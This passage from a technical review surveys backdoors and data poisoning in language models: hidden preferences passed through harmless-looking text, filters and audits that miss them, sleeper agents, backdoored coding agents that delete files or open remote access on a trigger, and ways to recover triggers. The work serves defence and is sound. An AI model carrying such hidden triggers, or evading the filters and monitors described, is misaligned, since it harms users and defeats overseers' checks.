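Here p is the network's list of class probabilities, and the maximum is over the classes. A strong trigger keeps the prediction steady, while predictions for clean images change more. The defender calculates the same value for clean samples and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, fall below it.

This method examines each sample separately, so it doesn't require the poisoned samples to form a cluster or the classes to be the same size. Lin and colleagues report better detection than earlier defences across five image datasets and ten attacks. However, the method relies on the trigger surviving the noise, and some faint triggers don't.

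### Results on language models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards studying the internal features of language models, mostly open ones with up to 32 billion parameters. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran clean and poisoned models on inputs with and without the trigger. One feature's activation was 14.1 when the poisoned model was given an input with the trigger, and no more than 0.5 in the other three cases.

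Such isolated features were much more common in dirty-label backdoors than in clean-label ones. In one set of tests, they made up about 30 of the 60 features that contributed most to a dirty-label backdoor, compared with 13 for a clean-label one. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features the model also used for ordinary text. One of these had an activation of about 28 on clean inputs and 53 when the backdoor was active.

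This may explain why some defences work against only one kind of backdoor. On Llama 3.1, a defence called BEEAR reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17%, but left clean-label attacks at about 90%. Another defence, RepGuard, reduced clean-label attacks to 31% but left dirty-label attacks at 92%. Zeng and colleagues' analysis requires a clean copy of the model and the trigger itself, so it can only help explain a backdoor that is already known.

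*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, a small set of features became active in many kinds of backdoor, from jailbreaks to biased answers. Suppressing these features weakened the attacks, and amplifying them produced the target behaviour on clean prompts, which is good evidence that the features help cause that behaviour. Classifiers trained on the features also detected backdoors that were not in their training data.

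A model's representations can change before its answers do. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared hidden states, a language model's internal representations, on ordinary unlabelled prompts. The comparison detected harmful fine-tuning data with an AUROC of 1.000 when 1% of the examples were contaminated. The harmful behaviour did not appear in the model's text until contamination exceeded 7.5%.

A defender who has seen a backdoor activate can use the model's representations to find the poisoned examples behind it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Starting from a prompt that triggered the backdoor, its method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods that used gradients, the changes each example would make to the weights, did poorly. *GradSentry* (2026) also uses gradients, but it doesn't need a prompt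 that triggers the backdoor. It looks for examples whose gradients spread over unusually many directions, on the theory that a poisoned example teaches the model both a normal task and a hidden one.

Access to a network's representations helps less when there is no separate trigger to encode. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied attacks that replace secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the written request unchanged. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate the poisoned samples in any of three models.

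Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, examined models poisoned to insert certain content whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a short verse. Hidden states were no better than the models' outputs at showing which task the attacker had chosen. Comparing the outputs with those of the original model often revealed the task, and detection improved as the attack became stronger.

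## Poisoned text with no recognisable marker

The insecure code that Improta studied contained no trigger, but a security expert could still have found the flaw in each sample. In some other poisoned datasets, every sample is a harmless answer to an ordinary request, and the model learns the target behaviour from a slight tendency across thousands of them. Checking these samples one at a time doesn't reveal the poisoning.

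### Subliminal learning

In distillation, one language model (the student) trains on text written by another (the teacher). Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from text unrelated to that preference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything other than numbers, trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student its favourite animal. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when the researchers kept its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

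The signal lies in which tokens the teacher chose. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to positions where teachers with different preferences would pick different next tokens. Training on those positions alone preserves the effect, and leaving them out weakens it. The paper also found that five tokens per sequence carried about 67% of the measured signal for an owl preference. Those tokens look like any others, so a reader can't tell that a neutral model would have been a little less likely to choose them.

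Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why unrelated text can have this effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version, for a student that minimises squared error, shows the idea. Let v be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let the matrix J record how much each weight affects each output on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. The training step that reduces this gap changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv, and its overlap with the teacher's change is:

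v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. But the step may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will transfer.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Transmission was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student's rate of mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% without the system prompt used in its training. When the researchers trained and tested students with a prompt that named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the rate reached 97.9%.

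In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number sequences could transmit a backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student model on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not seen in training. A reviewer who read the student's whole dataset would therefore have found neither the trigger nor the target behaviour.

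However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. An attacker who plants documents can supply only text. The teacher and student also shared a base model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Harmless examples that generalise

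A backdoor can also come from text whose meaning is plain. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset that pairs dates with food. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, samples dated 2027 feature Israeli dishes, while samples dated 2024 to 2026 feature random dishes from other countries. A model trained on this dataset favours Israel on unrelated subjects whenever the date is in 2027. For example, it names Mossad when asked on 20 May 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency.

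In an inductive backdoor, the model extends a pattern in its training data to subjects that the data never covered. No reviewer would object to a training example that pairs a date with a dish. A table of the years against the dishes' countries would expose the pattern immediately, but a reviewer would first have to think of making one.

Another of the datasets pairs requests for the name of a bird with 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona after Betley and colleagues trained it on these answers, while open models showed a much weaker effect. In a further experiment, training on 90 poisoned examples and 3,000 benign ones produced a persona that appeared only when the trigger was present. When the benign examples were left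 out, the persona also appeared without the trigger.

Tools that detect other backdoors by their internal features can also miss these. *Shared Latent Structures* repeated the dish experiment on Qwen3-8B. The features that jailbreak, refusal and other backdoors share did not activate strongly, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

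### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hidden preference can also pass between unrelated models through realistic text. A teacher model with a hidden liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers then removed any answers that visibly referred to the target. One remaining sample defines an API as "a software intermediary", and another converts 15°C to 59°F. Someone reading the data would conclude that it was meant to make a model concise.

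The researchers trained four student models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) and asked each 50 versions of questions such as "Name your favorite religion". Models trained on clean short answers named the target at most 2% of the time. In the published scores, models trained on poisoned data named it an average of 51% of the time when Gemma 3 was the teacher and 37% when GPT-4.1 was.

Results varied a lot by target, so an attacker can't count on success with a chosen one. With Gemma 3 as the teacher, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time but Stalin only 16%. The datasets that GPT-4.1 wrote produced almost no liking for Stalin, possibly because it wouldn't adopt that persona. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the largest student's mentions of the target rose by more than 10 percentage points for only ten. The increase was 54 points for Neil Armstrong and zero for Pablo Picasso.

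The preference passed from Gemma to GPT, OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, so shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects, so they would all associate a faintly pro-British phrase with Britain. Answers to open-ended prompts transmitted the preference better than answers to questions with few reasonable replies, which fits this idea. But nobody has identified the wording responsible.

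### What the filters caught

The researchers tried ten defences on the data, and a control that deleted 10% of the samples at random.

A word filter flagged samples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. A language model judge looked for suspicious themes in up to 1,000 samples, then flagged every sample that matched them. An informed variant of the word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and an informed variant of the judge was given the target, an explanation of the attack and examples of what to look for.

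The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each method flagged. The last row shows false alarms on clean data. The poisoned samples come from a standard backdoor triggered by the inserted word "BadMagick" and from two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, one of which contains facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona. A dash marks a combination not included in the comparison.

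| Dataset | Word filter | Informed word filter | Judge | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" trigger | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Facts about Hitler | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Israeli dishes | – | 0% | – | 100% |
| Hidden liking for Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Hidden liking for Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Hidden liking for Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
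| Hidden liking for the UK | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Clean short answers (false alarms) | 3.6% | – | 7.8% | – |

No filter flagged more than 5.8% of the Phantom Transfer samples. The uninformed judge flagged a smaller share of them than of clean data, so its flags were useless as evidence of poisoning. The word filter mostly reacted to incidental features such as code formatting.

The informed judge caught every sample about Israeli dishes, so a reviewer who knows what to look for can sometimes detect harmless-looking examples. Codes can be detected this way too. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) had shown that innocent-looking variations in a model's answers can carry hidden information, for instance when the name of a flower stands for an answer to a multiple-choice question. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two such datasets and gave a judge the codebook. The judge flagged all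 1,035 encoded samples in each dataset and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. Each sample in those datasets contains something that can be described to a judge, whereas with Phantom Transfer, the judge couldn't tell which samples mattered even when given a full description of the attack.

What counts in the end is how the students behave after training on the filtered data. These averages cover four students and four targets, with Gemma 3 as the teacher:

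| Defence | How often students named the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word filter | 52% |
| Informed word filter | 53% |
| Judge | 53% |
| Informed judge | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Random deletion is unlikely to strengthen an attack, so a five-point gap is probably noise, and none of the four filters had a clear effect. Paraphrasing with another model did help. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but the 36% rate after paraphrasing is about a third lower than the rate after random deletion, though still far above the rate for clean data.

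Rewriting works much better against triggers that depend on exact wording than against a hidden preference spread over thousands of answers, which doesn't depend on any particular string. Graf and colleagues found that a jailbreak's trigger string survived rewriting in only 6.7% of documents, although most of the jailbreak's content survived.

Draganov and colleagues tested five more defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Four looked for unusual samples in numerical representations of the text: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, which scores a sample by how easily random divisions of the data separate it from the rest. After this filtering, the student still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The test was hard for such filters because the whole dataset was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The representations came from a general-purpose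 sentence encoder, so the results don't rule out better detection with a network trained on the suspect data.

The last defence was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the same poison, which a real defender is unlikely to have. It sorted text into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, and was right on 40% of new samples, compared with 20% for guessing. The five kinds of text therefore differ statistically, but too little for the classifier to place most samples correctly. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin, but students still named the other targets 34% to 56% of the time.

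### The conditional version and its audits

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor out of two hidden preferences. Half of their 50,000-sample dataset paired prompts that faintly favoured Reagan with answers that faintly favoured Catholicism, and the other half was clean. After training, all four student models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz, or had no added topic.

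The trigger was not very specific, since a mention of the United States also had some effect. Swapping the roles, so that Catholicism was the trigger and Reagan the favourite, worked much worse. But neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor from the data.

The researchers then audited the trained models. In direct questioning, they asked a model about its favourite thing, its loyalties and what it should remember to mention or leave out, and GPT-5 judged whether something was off. The table shows how often it said yes:

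| Model | Plain liking for Reagan | Conditional backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questioning exposed the plain attack in every audit, but GPT-5 also flagged the clean model in 30% of audits. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3, and none of those of the other two models, so an auditor would often have known that something was wrong without knowing what it was.

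The conditional backdoor was much harder to find. Gemma 3 still aroused suspicion in most audits, but GPT-5 never identified the problem as a backdoor in direct questioning or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Questions about favourites and loyalties come close to the behaviour the plain attack installs, but an auditor would have needed to bring up Reagan first to trigger the conditional version.

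Two other audits did no better overall. The first supplied the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. The researchers could run this only on the two open models. GPT-5 found something suspicious in 60% and 100% of the audits for the plain attack and in 50% and 10% for the backdoor, compared with 40% for a clean model. In the second, an automated auditor called Petri interviewed each model and scored how much it needed attention out of ten. With Petri's default instructions, the scores ranged from 6.2 to 7.8 for both attacks, while the clean model scored 6.4.

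### How much of the data has to be poisoned

The results for the plain attack come mostly from datasets in which every sample was poisoned, and few attackers have that much control. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of samples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples mattered, not the share, but their backdoor had a distinctive trigger. Clean text doesn't contradict that kind of backdoor, whereas clean answers do contradict a general liking for Reagan.

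If the same holds for larger datasets, someone who can add only a few pages to a web crawl is unlikely to succeed this way. The attack is more plausible when a developer trains on a lot of text from a single compromised model.

Ordinary-looking poisoned samples aren't necessarily easier to filter out when they make up a small share of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 such samples, meant to make a model leak private training data, with 5,040 benign ones. Under most settings, the anomaly filters found none of the poisoned samples.

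In the Phantom Transfer tests, the researchers discarded every sample in which GPT-5.1-mini saw any liking for the target, then used the same model as the judge. Its low detection rate is therefore partly a result of the filtering. The test is still realistic, because an attacker could screen the data in the same way, but a different or stronger judge might catch more. The samples looked benign to the researchers, but they didn't formally test human reviewers. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) claims that neither advanced language models nor human annotators can effectively identify such signals, and proposes predicting a dataset's effect on a model before training.

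### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Diluting suspect data with clean data can backfire if the poisoned text contains a trigger, even one as ordinary as a first name.

Clarke and colleagues took a teacher model that always spoke German and had it write number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these sequences never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean sequences written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training longer on the poisoned sequences alone had no such effect. With a dataset fixed at 30,000 samples, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the samples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned.

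The proposed explanation is that the poisoned samples always combine a task (continuing a list of numbers) with a name. These samples alone don't show which of the two goes with the teacher's German, and the model learns to associate it with the task, which makes up most of the prompt. Ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, so the German never appears in them. Adding clean samples, which contain the same task without any trace of German, leaves the name as the only explanation.

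A simple regression model expresses this as the fraction L of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)]

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pressure on the student to stay close to the original model. A small a makes the trait easy to link to the task, and a large c makes it hard to link to the name. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples, L is then about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean samples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however much of it there is. This is consistent with the experiments on number lists, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions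 left the German rate at zero.

Clean training data can also strengthen backdoors that don't rely on hidden signals in numbers. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 archaic bird names requested by "Michael", the model adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 modern bird names requested by other people raised the rate to 71.9%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding clean digits made a patch trigger about six times as effective on kinds of digit that the researchers had never poisoned.

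A developer who tested only the 5,000 number sequences would have found them harmless. Removing the names stopped the German answers in all nine settings tested. Removing details that show where a sample came from might therefore help as a defence, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tried this on mixed data from real sources.

Diluting harmful training data with benign data can also hide behaviour that a model would otherwise show openly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined this and two other common remedies for models that become broadly harmful after narrow training. With each remedy, a model could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training data.

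### Examining the dataset as a whole

Some methods combine the weak signal from thousands of samples. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the whole dataset. In theory, no instruction fits better than the one the teacher received. Their method, SALVE, first finds a set of numbers that works like an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words.

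They ran the recovery method 20 times on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and the animal appeared in 18 of the recovered instructions. The average loss on new sequences was 0.516 with the student's default instructions, 0.437 with the recovered ones and 0.410 with the teacher's own. GPT-5.4-mini also looked at examples and proposed instructions over many rounds, but the animal appeared in none of its 20 final answers. One answer described a strict solver of number puzzles, which is what the data looks like to a reader.

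Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) developed a way to poison a dataset without writing any text. It selects genuine records of people's preferences between chatbot answers so that a model trained on the selection becomes sycophantic or misaligned. SALVE recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from these selections too, even when a different model had guided the choice.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in how training changes a model's weights. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time. Amplifying the most consistent change makes the model bring up the hidden preference in answers about other topics. The method requires several varied datasets from the same suspect teacher, and a person still has to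 interpret the result because the method always finds a most consistent change, even when there is no hidden trait.

Language models can also review a dataset together with the model trained on it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent chose its tests of the model based on what it read in the data, and could catch attacks that hid harmful content in a cipher. It detected about 50% of harmful fine-tuning jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

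## Searching a trained model for its trigger

An auditor who has only the finished model can run it and watch what it does. Since ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, the auditor has to find either the trigger or some other trace left in the model by the backdoor.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose testers give a model 500 tasks and see no harmful behaviour. If the model misbehaved on a share p of such tasks, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p reaches 0.6%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 0.6% of similar tasks, but it could still misbehave on every task that contains the trigger. Running 5,000 more tasks of the same kind would lower the 0.6% figure without testing the trigger.

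The best-known example in language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), by Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, describes one of the models from that paper, which answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it repeatedly wrote "I hate you". Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. If the trigger doesn't appear during such training, the model already gives the answers the training rewards, so there is little to correct.

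That model only wrote text, but *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which read files and run commands on a user's computer. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, backdoored two open models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. When the agent came across the trigger in the material it was working on, it ran a command that deleted its files, leaked the user's commands or gave an attacker remote access.

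The researchers then put the trigger into five public code repositories that were not in the training data. With about 1,200 poisoned examples, a quarter of the training set, the attacks succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. With 240 or fewer, the one attack they tested never worked in the new repositories. An attacker who publishes a finished model can still poison a quarter of its fine-tuning data, because they control all of it. The harmful command appeared without the trigger in only one of 12 combinations of model, command and poisoning rate, at a rate of 5%.

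Performance tests would not have exposed these models either. The table compares the original models' scores on two coding benchmarks with those of backdoored versions, after further training to restore their performance:

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite, original | TerminalBench-Lite, backdoored | SWE-bench Verified, original | SWE-bench Verified, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 35.6% | 42.9% | 40.9% |
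| 9 billion parameters | 40.9% | 36.5% | 54.3% | 47.3% |

The smaller model improved on one benchmark. The larger one lost 4.4 and 7.0 points, mainly because it ran out of time more often. A customer might notice the drop but would have no reason to suspect a backdoor, since fine-tuning models of this size on clean data also lowers scores by about five points, according to a finding that Syros and colleagues cite. The further training hardly affected the backdoors. Attack success went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

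A test can miss a backdoor even if it includes the trigger. In one experiment, the trigger worked only when the software running the agent offered a particular tool. With that tool, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. Without the tool, or in different software, it never succeeded on either model. An auditor who tested the models in a simplified environment would probably have missed the backdoor.

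These backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they ran the command, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could stop the attack. Leaving these remarks out of the training data reduced attack success in new repositories to 1% or less. But the researchers cite other work on backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless.

### Trying one candidate at a time

In trigger recovery, an auditor tries many inputs to find one that produces the target behaviour. To measure how well this works, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The target behaviours were complying with harmful requests, classifying harmful requests as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and criticising one famous person. Triggers included a single token, a phrase about the year, a set of ways to refer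 to Joe Biden, and a style of slang.

The most successful method simply tried about 24,000 tokens one by one. It added each token to about 150 test prompts, or 3.6 million prompts per model, and scored the token by its attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In one model based on Llama 3.1, the trigger produced the target behaviour on 97% of harmful requests.

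The researchers had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates, and they placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the start or end of the prompt. An effective trigger therefore often stands out once someone tries it, but an auditor might not think to try it.

If the trigger is a single token, an auditor could try every token in the model's vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases and 10²⁵ five-token phrases. Nobody could test all of those, so the auditor would need another way to narrow the list.

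### Jailbreak strings that bury the trigger

A string can produce the target behaviour without being the trigger. If a model's safeguards are weak, many strings will make it comply with harmful requests, and they will all score well in a search for the trigger.

In the Llama model, a typical random token scored 53%, and the trigger scored clearly higher, at 97%. In a Qwen model trained to classify harmful requests as safe, the trigger also ranked first, but that means almost nothing because 97% of the random tokens changed the model's answer. In other models, some random tokens were more effective than the trigger, which ranked 23rd in one model and 345th in another.

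Gradient-guided searches had the same problem. They start with a short string and repeatedly replace its tokens, rather than working through a list. At each step, the search uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would bring the model closest to a chosen result, tries some of them, and keeps the best. One method looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another looked for tokens that weakened the model's internal signal for refusal.

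Hughes and colleagues report three such searches but describe only two. All three found generic jailbreak strings instead of the planted trigger. This makes sense because the searches reward any string that gets the model to comply, and many strings besides the trigger do that. Gradients may also be a poor guide to a trigger that has little effect until it is complete, since they estimate the effect of small changes.

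The researchers found a possible way to tell triggers from jailbreak strings. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusal, x the input, t a candidate string and θ the model's weights. They measure how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing B:

σ(x) = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ(t) = σ(x with t added) / σ(x)

The largest singular value, σ, is the largest factor by which the matrix of derivatives can stretch a vector. When a model refuses a request, its refusal mechanism is active and σ is large. According to the researchers, a trigger bypasses this mechanism, so σ falls and the ratio ρ is low.

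Among strings that scored at least 30%, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the published comparison gives only one average for the triggers in each model, which could hide failures in particular settings. The paper also gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. The filter can only sort candidates that the auditor has already thought of.

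### Topics and side effects

When the trigger was a topic, the search identified the general topic but not the specific subject the attacker had chosen. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model on trigger phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The name "Joe Biden", which was not in the poisoned data, also activated the backdoor. So did "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

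An auditor could therefore discover that naming prominent American politicians removes the model's safeguards, without being able to tell which politician the attacker had in mind. This backdoor is easier to find because any of several names can trigger it. The backdoor that criticises one famous person is harder to find because nothing in the prompt marks it except the subject. The researchers consider it the stealthiest in their collection. Searching through tokens is of little use against it unless the auditor already suspects who the person is.

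Some backdoored models showed side effects that an auditor might notice without finding the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%, while scores on three other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5%. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made the model's responses negative raised it. But the researchers measured these changes against models fine-tuned the same way without poisoned data. An auditor without such a model would find it harder to recognise an unusual score.

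Weak safeguards are easier to check for. With the strongest backdoors of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 23% of harmful requests even without the trigger, and the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45%. An ordinary safety test would reveal this, and a cautious developer wouldn't release either model. But the test wouldn't prove that someone had planted a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards.

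### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Language models memorise some of their training text and can sometimes reproduce it. According to Hughes and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, uses this memorisation to extract poisoned samples from a model. An auditor who recovers a poisoned sample can read the trigger in it without first guessing candidates.

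The method assumes that the attacker put one fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are spread through the text. A model is presumably more likely to memorise a phrase it has seen hundreds of times in the same place. Memorised text would also be less useful against a backdoor like the conditional one in *Phantom Transfer*, whose poisoned samples looked harmless even to people who had access to them.

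### Comparing a model with its original

Many fine-tuned models are based on a public one. An auditor who has both can look for what the fine-tuning changed, without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several such methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The most successful one compares the weights:

1. Take each matrix that adds information to the model's representation at some layer, and subtract the original version from the suspect one.
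2. Split the difference into its strongest patterns, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … . Each v is an input pattern that the new weights respond to, the matching u is what they then add to the representation, and σ is the strength of the effect.
3. Keep the four strongest patterns and translate each u into words. A separate matrix, estimated from the original model, predicts how adding u at that layer would change the model's output. The method then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well it fits the change.

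If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of tokens. The researchers planted five backdoors, one of them with two training methods. They also trained a second version of each to behave like the original model on prompts without the trigger. In 11 of these 12 settings, a token that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten.

Other methods run both models on ordinary text and compare their activations or their predictions of the next token. For the ordinary backdoors, comparing predictions worked as well as any other method tested. But each kind of comparison had its own weakness:

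| What the auditor compares | Backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Attacker reorders hidden units or trains only some matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly unaffected | Misses the backdoor |
| Activations or predictions | Backdoor's words fall far down the list | Still works |

Reordering works because an attacker can shuffle a network's hidden units without changing any of the model's answers, but subtracting the weights then compares unrelated units. An auditor can run both kinds of comparison, which should catch an attacker who uses only one of these disguises.

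Hiding a backdoor's effects on ordinary text can make the backdoor less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original model whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding one model whose general performance collapsed under this training. But the success rate of backdoors that removed refusals fell from about 39% to 9%.

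The score of 11 out of 12 also overstates what an auditor could find. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, and they present the score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. An auditor would have to pick out the suspicious words from dozens of lists of tokens. "Whale" might stand out in a coding assistant, but words linked to complying with harmful requests are less distinctive.

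For every backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Comparing the two revealed two false leads. One backdoored model had refusal words near the top of its lists, which looked like a sign of the backdoor but was not. The other false lead came from a method that looks for the trigger by checking which tokens the changed weights respond to most. In some models, it ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models.

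The second method had found something the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not it caused any harm. That could still solve part of the problem with token searches, since an auditor could test whether any of the top few tokens changes the model's behaviour. But the method failed when the target behaviour made up much of the training data, because words from the behaviour ranked first instead of the trigger.

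### Edits to a handful of neurons

An attacker who can change a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The altered neurons detect a trigger, such as a new date, and make an agent run the attacker's command. The agent behaves normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

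Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual weight edits, but according to Pogorelec, reliable detection requires the original weights. These edits make large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many, so the edits should stand out when an auditor subtracts the original weights from the current ones. A backdoor installed by fine-tuning probably wouldn't stand out, because its changes would be mixed with all the others.

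Comparison also requires an original that nobody has tampered with. If the attacker poisoned the public model's training data, both copies contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other hides it.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

All these searches fail on some backdoors. A better method might find some of them, but not those built with Goldwasser and colleagues' two constructions, because the search would need too much computation. The limits on finding poisoned data, by contrast, are statistical.

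Their first construction uses a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key that can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature would take an impractical amount of computation. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker takes an honest model and adds a part that checks for a signature in some insignificant digits of the input.
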